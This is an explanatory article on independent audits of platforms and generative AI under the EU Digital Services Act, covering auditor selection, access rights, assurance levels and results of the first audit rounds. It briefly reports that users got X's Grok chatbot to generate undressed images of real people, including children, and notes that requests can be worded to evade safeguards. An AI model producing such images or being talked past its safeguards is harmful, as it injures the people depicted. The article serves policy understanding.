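# Independent audits of content-moderation and generative AI systems: auditor access and public disclosure

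## What is an independent audit of a platform or an AI system?

An independent audit is a structured examination in which a body separate from the company assesses whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria and reports its conclusion. Outside auditors have checked company accounts this way for generations, and more recently they have begun to audit content-moderation and generative AI systems. A content-moderation system is the rules, software and staff a platform uses to detect, remove, restrict or label what users post. A generative system is a product that produces text, images, audio or video with an AI model, together with its filters, instructions and connected tools. One product now often contains both, as when a social network offers a chatbot whose pictures go straight into users' feeds.

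Much of the practice comes from one law, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which covers marketplaces, social networks, app stores and travel platforms, among others. According to *The Digital Services Act* by the European Commission, the EU's executive, a service's duties grow with its role, size and impact. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. A designated service must assess the risks it poses to society, take measures against them and, at least once a year, pay for an independent audit of its compliance. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which will bring a generative system under the same yearly audit.

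### How the two kinds of system work

Platforms find posts to moderate through user notices and classifiers. The DSA requires a platform to let anyone report illegal content by giving the reasons, the exact web address, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith (Council of the European Union, 2022). People who report child sexual abuse need not give their name. Classifiers are programs trained on labelled examples to score each new post, for example on how likely a picture is to contain nudity. The platform chooses what happens at each score. The software might automatically remove posts above a high threshold and send those in a middle band to human reviewers, who apply written guidance and often work for contractors. A lower threshold catches more forbidden posts but also removes more harmless ones.

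The DSA's definition of content moderation covers removing a post, demoting it (showing it to fewer people), cutting off the user's income from it, and suspending the account. In most cases the company must tell the user what it did, on what ground, and whether software made the decision. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not let software alone decide the complaint. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions don't bind either side.

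What people see depends just as much on the recommender system, the software that suggests and orders posts. A post that stays up may reach ten people or ten million, and demotion lowers that number. An auditor who counted only removals would miss most of the recommender system's effect.

A generative system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model can continue a text or produce a picture that fits a description. Developers usually train the model further to refuse certain requests. They also add other parts around it. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions that the user does not normally see. An input filter can stop a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can stop the answer before it reaches the user. Tools let the model search the web, edit an uploaded photograph or post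 to an account. Some products also have a routing program that selects which of several models will answer.

The same model can therefore behave differently in two products, and a company can change its chatbot's behavior overnight by editing the prompt or adjusting a filter's threshold, without changing the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks of the audit. Moderation systems change too, but the problem is more severe for auditors of generative systems.

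### What counts as an audit, and what does not

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first DSA audit reports, defines an audit in general terms as a structured, objective and documented process of gathering evidence to determine whether specific criteria are met. Brundage and colleagues define it similarly, but add that the auditor may also check whether a company's own statements are accurate. The criteria matter most in both definitions, because an auditor can only test a claim that evidence could show to be false. For example, an auditor can test whether a platform answered nine in ten notices about threats within a day, but not whether the platform is safe.

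Four other activities often go by the same name.

The first is a company's own risk assessment. Each designated service must identify and analyse the systemic risks that stem from its service "and its related systems", both every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Systemic risks are risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, rights or elections. The company does this work itself, so it also decides what counts as part of the service. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three risk reports to date assessed Grok. One rated the dissemination of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle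 argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This is a legal argument from a forthcoming study, and the Commission has not yet settled the point. Either way, the omission is a problem for outside scrutiny, because an auditor who accepted X's view of what its service includes would also have left out Grok.

A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 forbidden requests and it refuses 970. The 97% refusal rate is an evaluation result. An auditor could use it as evidence, but would also have to ask what rate the company had committed to, whether the tester's requests resembled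 those of real users, and whether the version tested was the one on sale. An auditor who skipped these questions would make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which means treating a finding about one component as a finding about the whole.

Academic researchers choose their own questions and do not have to judge compliance. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. This is strong evidence that the explanations were unreliable, but an auditor would also have to determine whether TikTok had broken a legal duty by giving them.

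A regulator's investigation differs from an audit in its powers and consequences. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, one question is whether X carried out a separate risk assessment before the launch and sent it to the authorities. Such an investigation can end in a finding that the company broke the law. An auditor's opinion has no such force. Under the Commission's rules for DSA audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), audits are one of several sources of information for regulators.

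### Who audits whom

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relationship to the company being examined. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine it, usually through an internal audit department. In a second-party audit, someone with a stake in the company examines it, such as a bank that inspects the supplier of its customer-service chatbot. In a third-party audit, an outside body with no such stake examines the company. Only third-party audits are independent in the sense used here. The auditor of a designated service counts as a third party even though the service pays for the audit. Whether the payment weakens the auditor's independence in practice is a separate dispute.

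Third-party audits come about in several ways:

- The law may oblige a company to undergo an audit and to pay for it, as the DSA does.
- A regulator may commission the audit, choosing the auditor and setting the questions.
- A company may invite an auditor in by contract. This is how outsiders usually get to see non-public information about leading AI models, and Brundage and colleagues note that the terms rarely become public and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.
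- A certification body may check an organisation against a published standard and issue a certificate if it passes.
- An outsider may carry out an audit without permission, typically by running simulated user accounts and recording what the system shows them.

Solarova and colleagues call the simulated-account method "algorithmic auditing". This kind of auditing is hard to distinguish from academic research, and many researchers call any such experiment an "audit". Under the definition above, the work is an audit if the outsider states the criteria and reports a conclusion based on them.

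### How sure the auditor has to be

Auditors say they provide "assurance", meaning a justified increase in someone else's confidence. The first DSA audits were based on ISAE 3000, a standard the accountancy profession wrote for examinations of anything other than past financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international text, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the intended users' confidence. Those users must be people other than the party responsible for the subject, so a consultant who advises a platform's managers on improving their filters is not giving assurance, even if the work is thorough.

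The standard has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the auditor accepts of giving a clean conclusion when the company's information contains a material misstatement (an error or gap large enough to matter). Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. Under limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and performs fewer procedures, but still enough to make the result meaningful.

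Readers can tell the levels of assurance apart by the form of the conclusion. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive statement and limited assurance to a negative one, according to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a guide by the Kenyan accountancy institute ICPAK to checking sustainability reports. For a platform, a positive conclusion would be that it answered user notices within the legal time limit. A negative conclusion would be that the auditor found nothing to suggest that the platform had failed to do so. The negative conclusion can be true because the platform did well or because the auditor did not look very hard.

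DSA auditors must reach reasonable assurance, which the Commission describes as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that they have missed no misstatement. Omissions count as misstatements, so leaving a product out of a report can be as serious as describing it wrongly. Reasonable assurance still falls well short of a guarantee, and auditors of financial accounts have long complained of an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit rules out and what the auditor agreed to check. Brundage and colleagues place reasonable assurance at the second of four proposed AI Assurance Levels. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unworkable for now.

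ISAE 3000 also distinguishes engagements by who measures the subject. In an attestation engagement, the company or another party measures it and the auditor checks the result, while in a direct engagement the auditor measures it. An attestation engagement is cheaper, but the auditor starts from figures that someone else chose to collect.

### An example: a chatbot that undresses people

For example, a platform might have a built-in chatbot that edits photographs. Some users might find that it will produce sexualised images of real people, which the platform's rules forbid. An auditor would then have to decide whether the platform enforced those rules over the past year.

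The auditor would start with the platform's rules for users, the separate rules for what the chatbot may produce, the guidance for human reviewers, and any risk assessment from before the launch, including the dates when each was changed. These documents supply the criteria for the audit and may also show that the chatbot's developers permitted something the platform's rules prohibit. Checking that internal procedures exist and operate is called controls testing, and an auditor can do much of it without looking at any images.

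The auditor also needs the system prompt and the filter settings for every place where users can reach the chatbot, since a filter that works in the phone app may be missing from the website. These records should cover the whole year, because a company can tighten a filter right after a scandal, and tests run after the change would miss the earlier problem.

In substantive testing, the auditor uses the logs to check the system's actual results. The logs should cover requests, refusals, the images users received, complaints about those images, how long the platform took to act, and how many people its recommender system had shown the images to by then. A log of blocked requests is not enough, because it holds only what the filter caught. To estimate what the filter missed, the auditor has to draw a random sample of the images that got through and have someone judge them.

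Finally, the auditor can examine the model. An auditor with an ordinary account can establish that the chatbot currently complies with certain requests. An auditor with access to a version that has most of its safeguards removed, one of the forms of access that Brundage and colleagues list, can find out whether the underlying model is able to make the images. If it is, only the safeguards keep users from getting them, and a user who words a request to evade those safeguards will succeed. The auditor could use training records to check whether the model was trained on images of this kind.

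A designated service must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises. In a voluntary audit, the auditor sees only what the contract allows. If the contract covers the platform's policies but not its logs, the auditor can report that the platform had a rule against such images. The auditor should then issue a disclaimer of opinion on whether the rule worked, which is a statement that the auditor reaches no conclusion.

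## How does the EU's yearly audit of large platforms work?

Article 37 of the DSA sets out the yearly audit, and the European Commission laid down the details in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436. The audit covers every duty in the DSA's Chapter III that applies to the service, from the wording of its terms of use to its assessment of systemic risks. It also covers any commitments the company has made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Under the Commission's rules, each audited period begins where the last one ended. A new service's first period starts on the day the DSA's strictest duties begin to apply to it, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date. For ChatGPT, the first period should begin in December 2026 and the first report should be ready by about December 2027.

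### Choosing the auditor

The company chooses the auditor, but Article 37 rules out some candidates. In the text that the Council of the European Union published, an auditor may not have sold the company non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. No firm may audit a company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor also needs proven expertise in risk management and enough technical skill.

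The ban on other services is fairly wide. The European Commission's examples include software consultancy, staff training, moderating content as a subcontractor, and a one-off test of how well the company's moderation system performs. A firm that audits the company's financial accounts remains eligible. Tax advice also seems to fall outside the ban, since it is unrelated to the audited matters. No firm has reached the ten-year limit yet, because the first audited periods began in August 2023. A firm that has kept its client since then can stay until 2033.

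The company must check that the auditor meets these conditions. Several firms may share an audit and pool their expertise, so an accounting firm can bring in machine-learning specialists, but each firm must be independent. The company and the auditor then sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit, the contacts for data requests, the timetable and a way to settle disputes. The auditor must attach the agreement to the report.

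### What the auditor can demand

Before the auditor begins any procedure, the company must describe its internal controls for each obligation. These are any measures it uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance, such as a daily list of unanswered notices. The company must also hand over its past and present measurements, along with its benchmarks, which are the figures and definitions it uses to judge whether it complies. It must explain who makes the relevant decisions, which algorithms matter for the audit, and how those algorithms interact.

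After that, the auditor may ask for any other necessary information at any time. The right of access covers personal data, documents, databases, algorithmic systems, testing environments, staff and premises. It also covers contractors, so an auditor can ask for the training material that an outsourcing firm gives its moderators. The company must provide people who can explain the systems or operate a test environment, and it may not influence the auditor's choice of methods, by contract or otherwise.

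The rules give auditors access to what is "necessary for the performance of the audit". They do not mention source code or model weights, and a company could dispute whether an auditor needs a given file. However, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes the accounting firm EY as reporting that it inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system.

An auditor cannot fine a company that refuses a request. But every audit must assess whether the company cooperated with it, so a refusal can itself lead to a negative conclusion. If any part of the work was impossible, the auditor must also explain why in the report.

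### Assessing risk and setting the criteria

The auditor next estimates the audit risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about an obligation. The regulation divides it into three parts:

- Inherent risk comes from the service and the obligation themselves. A video app popular with children has a high inherent risk of breaching the rules on minors.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct a misstatement in time.
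- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters.

The auditor can directly reduce only the detection risk, by gathering more or better evidence, so it has to do more work when the other two risks are high. The analysis must cover each obligation separately and draw on earlier audits and Commission guidance where these exist. It may also use other platforms' audit reports. The auditor must update the analysis if new evidence changes the assessment of these risks.

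The audit criteria are harder to settle because the DSA uses many vague words, such as "timely" and "frequently". The delegated regulation requires auditors to define the criteria "on the basis of" information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel reports that Facebook's benchmarks define "timely" as 72 hours for user complaints, and treat a user as "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content after seven infringements in a year.

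Holznagel objects that an auditor who adopts such definitions is checking the company against the company's own reading of the law. Holznagel argues that the benchmarks should only supply compatible metrics and that auditors have to interpret the DSA themselves. The delegated regulation's preamble gives some support to the opposite view. Under the preamble, an auditor who has remarks about a company's benchmark should still give a conclusion of "positive with comments", which is a pass, if the company meets that benchmark. Even so, Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, and a delegated regulation can only supplement that law.

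The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000) also requires auditors to determine whether the criteria they are given are suitable, which includes being relevant, complete and neutral. If a platform defined "timely" as one year, that definition should fail the check.

The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or shortfalls would affect the conclusion. The threshold may be a number, such as a maximum share of late replies, or a description.

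### Gathering the evidence

Solarova and colleagues list five techniques that DSA auditors took over from financial auditing through ISAE 3000:

- Inspection means examining records, policies, code or system settings.
- Observation means watching someone else carry out a procedure.
- Inquiry means asking people who know, usually managers.
- Confirmation means getting evidence directly from a third party.
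- Re-performance means carrying out a procedure independently to see whether it works as documented.

The IAASB standard adds re-calculation and analytical procedures. An auditor might recalculate a platform's median reply time from the raw logs, or ask why removals stayed flat in a month when notices doubled. Inquiry alone is weak evidence, and auditors giving reasonable assurance cannot rely on it alone to establish that a control is in place. However, auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them.

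Auditors use these techniques in both controls testing and substantive testing, and the results can differ. Suppose a platform scans every upload for terrorist videos. Controls testing may show that the scanner ran on every upload all year and that staff investigated each breakdown, while substantive testing, which checks the results, may show that the scanner missed half of the videos. ISAE 3000 requires evidence that controls work in practice only if the auditor relies on them or cannot get enough evidence any other way. The DSA rules are stricter and require auditors to examine both the controls and the company's actual compliance for every obligation.

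Solarova and colleagues argue that the five techniques suit a ledger better than a recommender system, because they check a system at one moment and a recommender keeps changing. Logs from the whole audited period partly solve this problem, but they show only how the system treated its actual users. An auditor who wants to know how it would treat a 13-year-old with a new account has to test it.

When auditors work from a sample, it must represent the whole audited period and take account of changes to the service, personalisation and vulnerable groups. The company may not interfere with the sampling, and the auditor must justify the sample's size in the report. For content moderation, *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples drawn before moderation, which show what people upload, from samples drawn afterwards, which show what users see. A sample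 drawn only after moderation excludes posts the platform removed, so auditors cannot use it to find wrongful removals.

### When the auditor must test an algorithm

The delegated regulation distinguishes a "substantive analytical procedure", which assesses information such as documents or logs to judge risks or compliance, from a "test", which is a measurement, an experiment or another check. Article 10(5) requires auditors to use both when checking the company's internal controls. When checking compliance, they must do the analysis for every obligation, but need to run tests only where they have "reasonable doubts" or consider tests necessary. An auditor with no such doubts could therefore review a recommender system's documents and logs but never test it with a simulated account.

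A single source is enough to raise reasonable doubts. It can be the auditor's own scepticism about the company's information, an event during the audit, such as a crisis, or something from outside, such as Commission guidance or a report by the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators.

Holznagel calls the threshold questionable and argues that a regulator's decision to open an investigation should also count. Holznagel also questions how an auditor could have no doubts, given how much research and press coverage there is about harm from recommender systems. The regulation's list of sources is open-ended, so auditors may read it this way, but the wording doesn't require them to. Auditors may also run tests when they have no doubts, because Article 10(5) sets only a minimum.

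The preamble is inconsistent on this point. One passage calls for tests "in certain cases", while another says methods for auditing algorithmic systems should include them. Its examples of tests include independently reproducing a company's accuracy figures, running experiments in simulated environments, scraping data, and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail. For chat functions built on large language models, auditors should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are.

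Audits of the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks have additional rules. The auditor must examine whether the company identified its risks properly, whether and how it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, and whether it correctly identified which new features needed an assessment before launch. The auditor must also compare the situation before and after the company introduced measures against those risks. Even for these duties, tests of algorithms are compulsory only under the same conditions.

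### From conclusions to an opinion

The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The comments may concern the company's benchmarks or recommend improvements, but they may not cast doubt on compliance. If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance, it must explain why in the report.

The overall opinion is negative if any individual conclusion is negative. If none is, a single "positive with comments" conclusion makes the overall opinion "positive with comments". This rule is stricter than ISAE 3000, in which the IAASB lets the auditor judge whether an organisation that complies with nine legal provisions and breaches a tenth has complied as a whole. Under the DSA rule, a platform that publishes one report late may get the same overall opinion as one that ignores most of its duties, so readers need the individual conclusions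 to tell them apart.

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report.

### One obligation from start to finish

Article 16(5) shows how the steps fit together. When someone reports illegal content and leaves contact details, the platform must tell them its decision without undue delay and explain how to challenge it. If the platform used software to process the notice or decide on it, the platform must say so in the same message under Article 16(6). Suppose a video platform receives two million such notices a year.

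The platform's benchmark might be to send the message within 24 hours of the decision. The auditor has to judge whether this is a fair reading of "without undue delay", and also has to notice that the 24 hours start only once the decision is made. A platform that left a notice unread for three months, then made a decision and sent the message within an hour, would meet this benchmark. The three-month delay would fall under Article 16(6), which requires timely decisions.

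Inherent risk is high if notices arrive in 24 languages and through several forms, and control risk is high if the message to the reporter goes out only after a reviewer fills in a field by hand. The auditor might set criteria that every reporter with a working address gets a message, that it arrives within the benchmark time, and that it states the decision and how to challenge it. The materiality threshold might be 1% of messages missing or wrong.

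To test the controls, the auditor inspects the message templates and the code that sends them, asks engineers what happens when the sending program crashes, and watches reviewers close some notices. The auditor also reruns the company's daily check, which compares decisions with messages sent. If an alert about unsent messages went off in March and nobody responded, the control existed but did not operate.

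In substantive testing, the auditor can match the full year's log of decisions against the log of outgoing messages. If 1% of decisions had no matching message, 20,000 people would have received no answer. The logs don't show whether each message described the decision correctly, so someone has to read a sample. If 2% of the messages are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of including none of them. With a sample of 150, that chance falls to about 5%. Errors may also cluster in one language, so the auditor should draw a separate sample for each language.

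The auditor could ask some of the people who reported content whether they received a confirmation message, or submit notices itself and wait for the answers. Holznagel notes that testers sent platforms notices this way under the NetzDG, Germany's earlier law on social networks.

The auditor's conclusion is positive if nearly everyone received a prompt and accurate message. It is positive with comments if the auditor accepts the 24-hour benchmark but recommends a shorter one. If Polish users received no messages for two months, the auditor must record the breach even though the platform has since fixed the fault. A negative conclusion on this point alone would make the overall opinion negative.

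EY gave no conclusion on Article 16(5) in its first audit of Facebook, because the Commission was investigating the company. For the neighbouring duty to confirm receipt of a notice, EY wrote that it had "inspected a submission" and found that Facebook sent the confirmation automatically. Holznagel complains that such descriptions are too abstract to show how much the auditors tested.

### The dispute over the rules

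The Commission published a draft in May 2023 and received 44 replies. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), auditing firms found it difficult to set criteria without benchmarks from the companies or third parties. They feared that results would not be comparable and that their independence might suffer.

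CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, proposed in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023) that the early audits cover only "binary" obligations, which a company either clearly meets or does not. Auditors would add the other obligations as regulators and courts clarified them. The first audit would check only whether controls existed at a single point in time, and audits in later years would assess whether they worked. CCIA Europe also wanted the rules to bar auditors from interpreting the law, limit their access to personal data, and prevent one negative conclusion from deciding the overall opinion.

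The request for settled criteria has a reasonable basis, since two platforms that behave identically can get different results if their auditors read "timely" differently. But waiting for the courts would have left the vaguest duties, including those on systemic risk, unaudited for years.

Researchers worried more about what a narrow set of measurements would miss. In *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, a response for the German think tank SNV (now called interface), Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) asked for standardised "risk scenarios" so that readers could compare how platforms handled the same risk. They criticised numerical benchmarks for a risk's probability and severity. They also wanted auditors to consult, or at least be officially encouraged to consult, civil society groups, affected users and independent experts. They added that auditors should consider all types of research,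 not only studies by researchers vetted under the DSA.

The Commission rejected most of the industry's requests. The final text requires reasonable assurance on every obligation from the first year, over a whole period, and keeps the broad right of access and the strict rule for the overall opinion. The memorandum describes the consulted parties as "unanimous" in proposing reasonable assurance, although CCIA Europe had written that this level might not be appropriate. Companies got part of what they wanted on criteria, since their own benchmarks became the starting point. The text does not require auditors to avoid legal interpretation, but according to Holznagel, EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions of legal interpretation.

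The final rules adopted less of what the researchers asked for. They contain no standard risk scenarios, and they don't require auditors to consult anyone outside the company, only to list any third parties they did consult. CCIA Europe asked for the removal of the rule that auditors examine whether and how a company tested its assumptions with affected groups. The rule was kept, but it concerns the company's consultation, not the auditors'.

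The regulation's substance has not changed since its publication on 2 February 2024. The official legal database still gives that date for the current consolidated version, and the European Commission issued a correction on 8 March 2024. Official interpretations of the DSA can still change the audits without any amendment. Solarova and colleagues cite the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as an example. An auditor can use such guidelines to question a platform's benchmarks. If the guidelines point to a risk in the audit, they can also raise the reasonable doubts that make tests compulsory.

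## What have the platform audits found, and how far can they be trusted?

Designated services published their first audit reports in late 2024 and their second in late 2025, and the third set is now coming out. In the first two rounds, auditors concluded that services met most of their obligations, yet they gave nearly every service a negative overall opinion. The most detailed counts are in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), which covers 19 reports, and its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 and compares the two years. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

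| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services counted | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

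### Why nearly every service fails overall

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and each service has dozens of obligations. According to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*, Meta counted 54 evaluated provisions in its first audit. Suppose a service has 54 conclusions and each has a 6% chance of being negative, independently of the others. The chance that none is negative is 0.94^54, or about 3.5%. At the first round's rate of 11%, it would be about 0.2%. The rate would have to fall to about 1.3% for half of such services to have no negative conclusions. Real failures cluster, because a platform with poor records will fail several obligations at once, so somewhat more services avoid a negative opinion than these figures predict.

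The overall opinion therefore hardly changes when the number of failures halves. It also means different things in different reports. X's second-round auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open, even though KPMG found no negative conclusion on any single obligation in that audit. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. The reports on Snapchat, Stripchat and Pornhub did not explicitly state an overall opinion, so KPMG inferred one from the conclusions on each obligation.

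### What the percentages leave out

KPMG's percentages for individual obligations add up to 100% in both years without a category for obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. Those appear only in its charts by service and by article. They are most common at Zalando, Facebook and Instagram, where they make up between 17% and 20% of the obligations. Leaving them out can make a service's results look considerably better. If an auditor passes 72 of 100 obligations without comment and reaches no conclusion on 17, the service is 72% positive when all 100 are counted and 87% positive when the 17 are excluded.

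The missing obligations are also not a random selection, because most of those at Facebook and Instagram concern matters that the Commission is investigating, where one would expect more breaches than usual.

The two rounds also cover different sets of services. Four of the 23 services in the second round were new, and one of these, the pornography site Stripchat, had the only wholly positive result. Stripchat's auditor, like Wikipedia's, gave opinions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation within the article.

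KPMG is itself a DSA auditor. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's clients included TikTok and AliExpress, so the firm was partly summarising its own opinions, and the same document lists its DSA compliance experts. Anyone can check KPMG's counts against the published reports. Its description of the trend as "steady improvement" needs more caution, because the same numbers would result if auditors had become more lenient.

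Some of the improvement is probably real. In the first round, KPMG traced negative conclusions mainly to missing controls, incomplete records, procedures that staff hadn't followed, and processes too new to have run properly for the whole audit period. A company can fix many of these problems within a year. But neither a negative conclusion for missing records nor the later addition of those records establishes how well the company treats users.

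### Where the auditors found most failures

Article 16(5) had the worst results of the second round. It requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about their notices and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of audit reports, up from 15% a year earlier, and a positive one without comments in only 19%. Negative conclusions on another Article 16 duty, to process notices in a timely, diligent and objective way, fell from 36% to 14% over the same period. Platforms now seem better at deciding on notices than at telling people the result. Article 16 applies to about 20 of the audited services, so one platform can change these percentages by around five points.

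Other duties towards users got worse as well:

- Negative conclusions on telling users the outcome of a complaint rose from 15% to 24%.
- For trusted flaggers, the approved organisations whose notices platforms must handle first, they rose from none to 23%. Some platforms had no technical means of recognising a trusted flagger's notice when it arrived.
- On suspending people who repeatedly send unfounded notices or complaints, they rose from 15% to 25%. Some companies had no system for tracking repeat offenders.

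Between 13% and 25% of conclusions on the recommender-system rules were negative in the first round, and none were in the second. Those rules require a platform to explain its main ranking criteria and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, so a platform can meet them and still recommend harmful videos. Negative conclusions on manipulative interface design fell from about 26% to 5%, or one platform. Its auditor objected to endless scrolling and time-limited promotional offers, one of the few findings that concern a product's design more than the paperwork around it.

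Wikipedia's results worsened the most. It was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the highest share in the second, about 23%. Copying article-level opinions to every obligation may have exaggerated the change, since one failed article then counts several times. The change was not due to a new auditor, because Albert found that only AliExpress and X had changed firms. Either Wikipedia's compliance got much worse within a year or the same auditor judged it much more strictly, and KPMG's figures don't show which. The same uncertainty applies to every year-on-year comparison in the table.

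### The third round

By 1 December 2026, companies had not yet published all of the third-round reports, so there is no count to compare with KPMG's. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists three additions to what the audits cover: the EU's code of conduct on disinformation (for the companies that signed it), new rules on giving researchers access to data, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines on protecting minors.

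Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now measure their child protection against those guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI had to judge whether a measure was good enough, which is harder than checking whether Pornhub had documented its choice.

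Another auditor gave Stripchat a wholly positive audit. Four months after it was published, on 26 March 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos had all failed to protect minors, partly because they had not assessed the risks thoroughly enough, as Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*. The Commission's view is not final, and the audit may have covered an earlier period. Still, a parent who relied on the audit opinions would have wrongly distinguished between two sites that the Commission faults for much the same thing.

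The companies' own risk assessments for 2026, which the auditors have to judge, discuss generative AI throughout. Google added risks about people who turn to AI when they are thinking of suicide, and about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it remained unclear what share of all synthetic videos on the platform these made up. X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. According to Scott and Jahangir, however, X mostly treated this as a risk from images made elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, made such images.

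### Obligations without a conclusion

Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, criticises the auditors for skipping obligations under investigation, avoiding legal interpretation, testing little, reviewing risk assessments only for procedure, and giving no assurance on algorithms. The examples come mainly from EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube.

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duties to write clear terms of use, handle notices and complaints properly, avoid manipulative design, protect minors, and assess and reduce systemic risks. KPMG gave no conclusion on six provisions for TikTok. A company's summary can leave such provisions out. MSPoweruser reports that Meta claimed over 90% full compliance across its 54 evaluated provisions, with five areas needing adjustment. If those five were the only shortfalls, 49 of the 54 passed, which is 72% of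 the 68 provisions when the 14 without a conclusion are included.

The auditors say they lack enough evidence for an opinion. EY, for example, wrote that the Commission's investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence" about Facebook's compliance. The approach comes from the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In its position paper, the group advises auditors to refrain, in many cases, from a conclusion on any obligation that the Commission is investigating. It also supplied a model report with wording for a disclaimer of opinion, and KPMG found that most auditors followed it. Albert suspects that auditors are also worried about liability, because an auditor who passes a platform shortly before the Commission fines it could face legal or professional consequences.

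Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip an obligation because a regulator is looking at it. The law protects sensitive information by letting companies redact the public version of a report. Meta had not obstructed the work either, since EY wrote that the company had cooperated fully. A company might claim a right not to help prove a case against itself, but Holznagel considers that right very limited for companies, and the auditors had not raised it.

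The evidence argument gives auditors some reason to withhold a positive conclusion. The Commission may hold complaints or statements from former employees that no auditor has seen, and these might contradict a clean opinion. The argument gives auditors much less reason to withhold a negative conclusion. EY feared contrary evidence, meaning evidence that Facebook was breaking the law. If an auditor has already found a breach in the company's own records, more evidence of that kind will only confirm it. An auditor could therefore withhold a clean opinion during an investigation and still report every failure it finds.

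FTI Consulting audited X in the first round, while the Commission was investigating how the company handled systemic risks, and gave negative conclusions on two of the provisions under investigation. No other first-round auditor gave a negative conclusion on the risk duties. X has since replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. The second report (X, 2025) has 86 pages, compared with 350 for the first.

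Albert points out that an investigation and any appeals can last for years, and during that time no auditor would give an opinion on the duties most in doubt. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed this practice.

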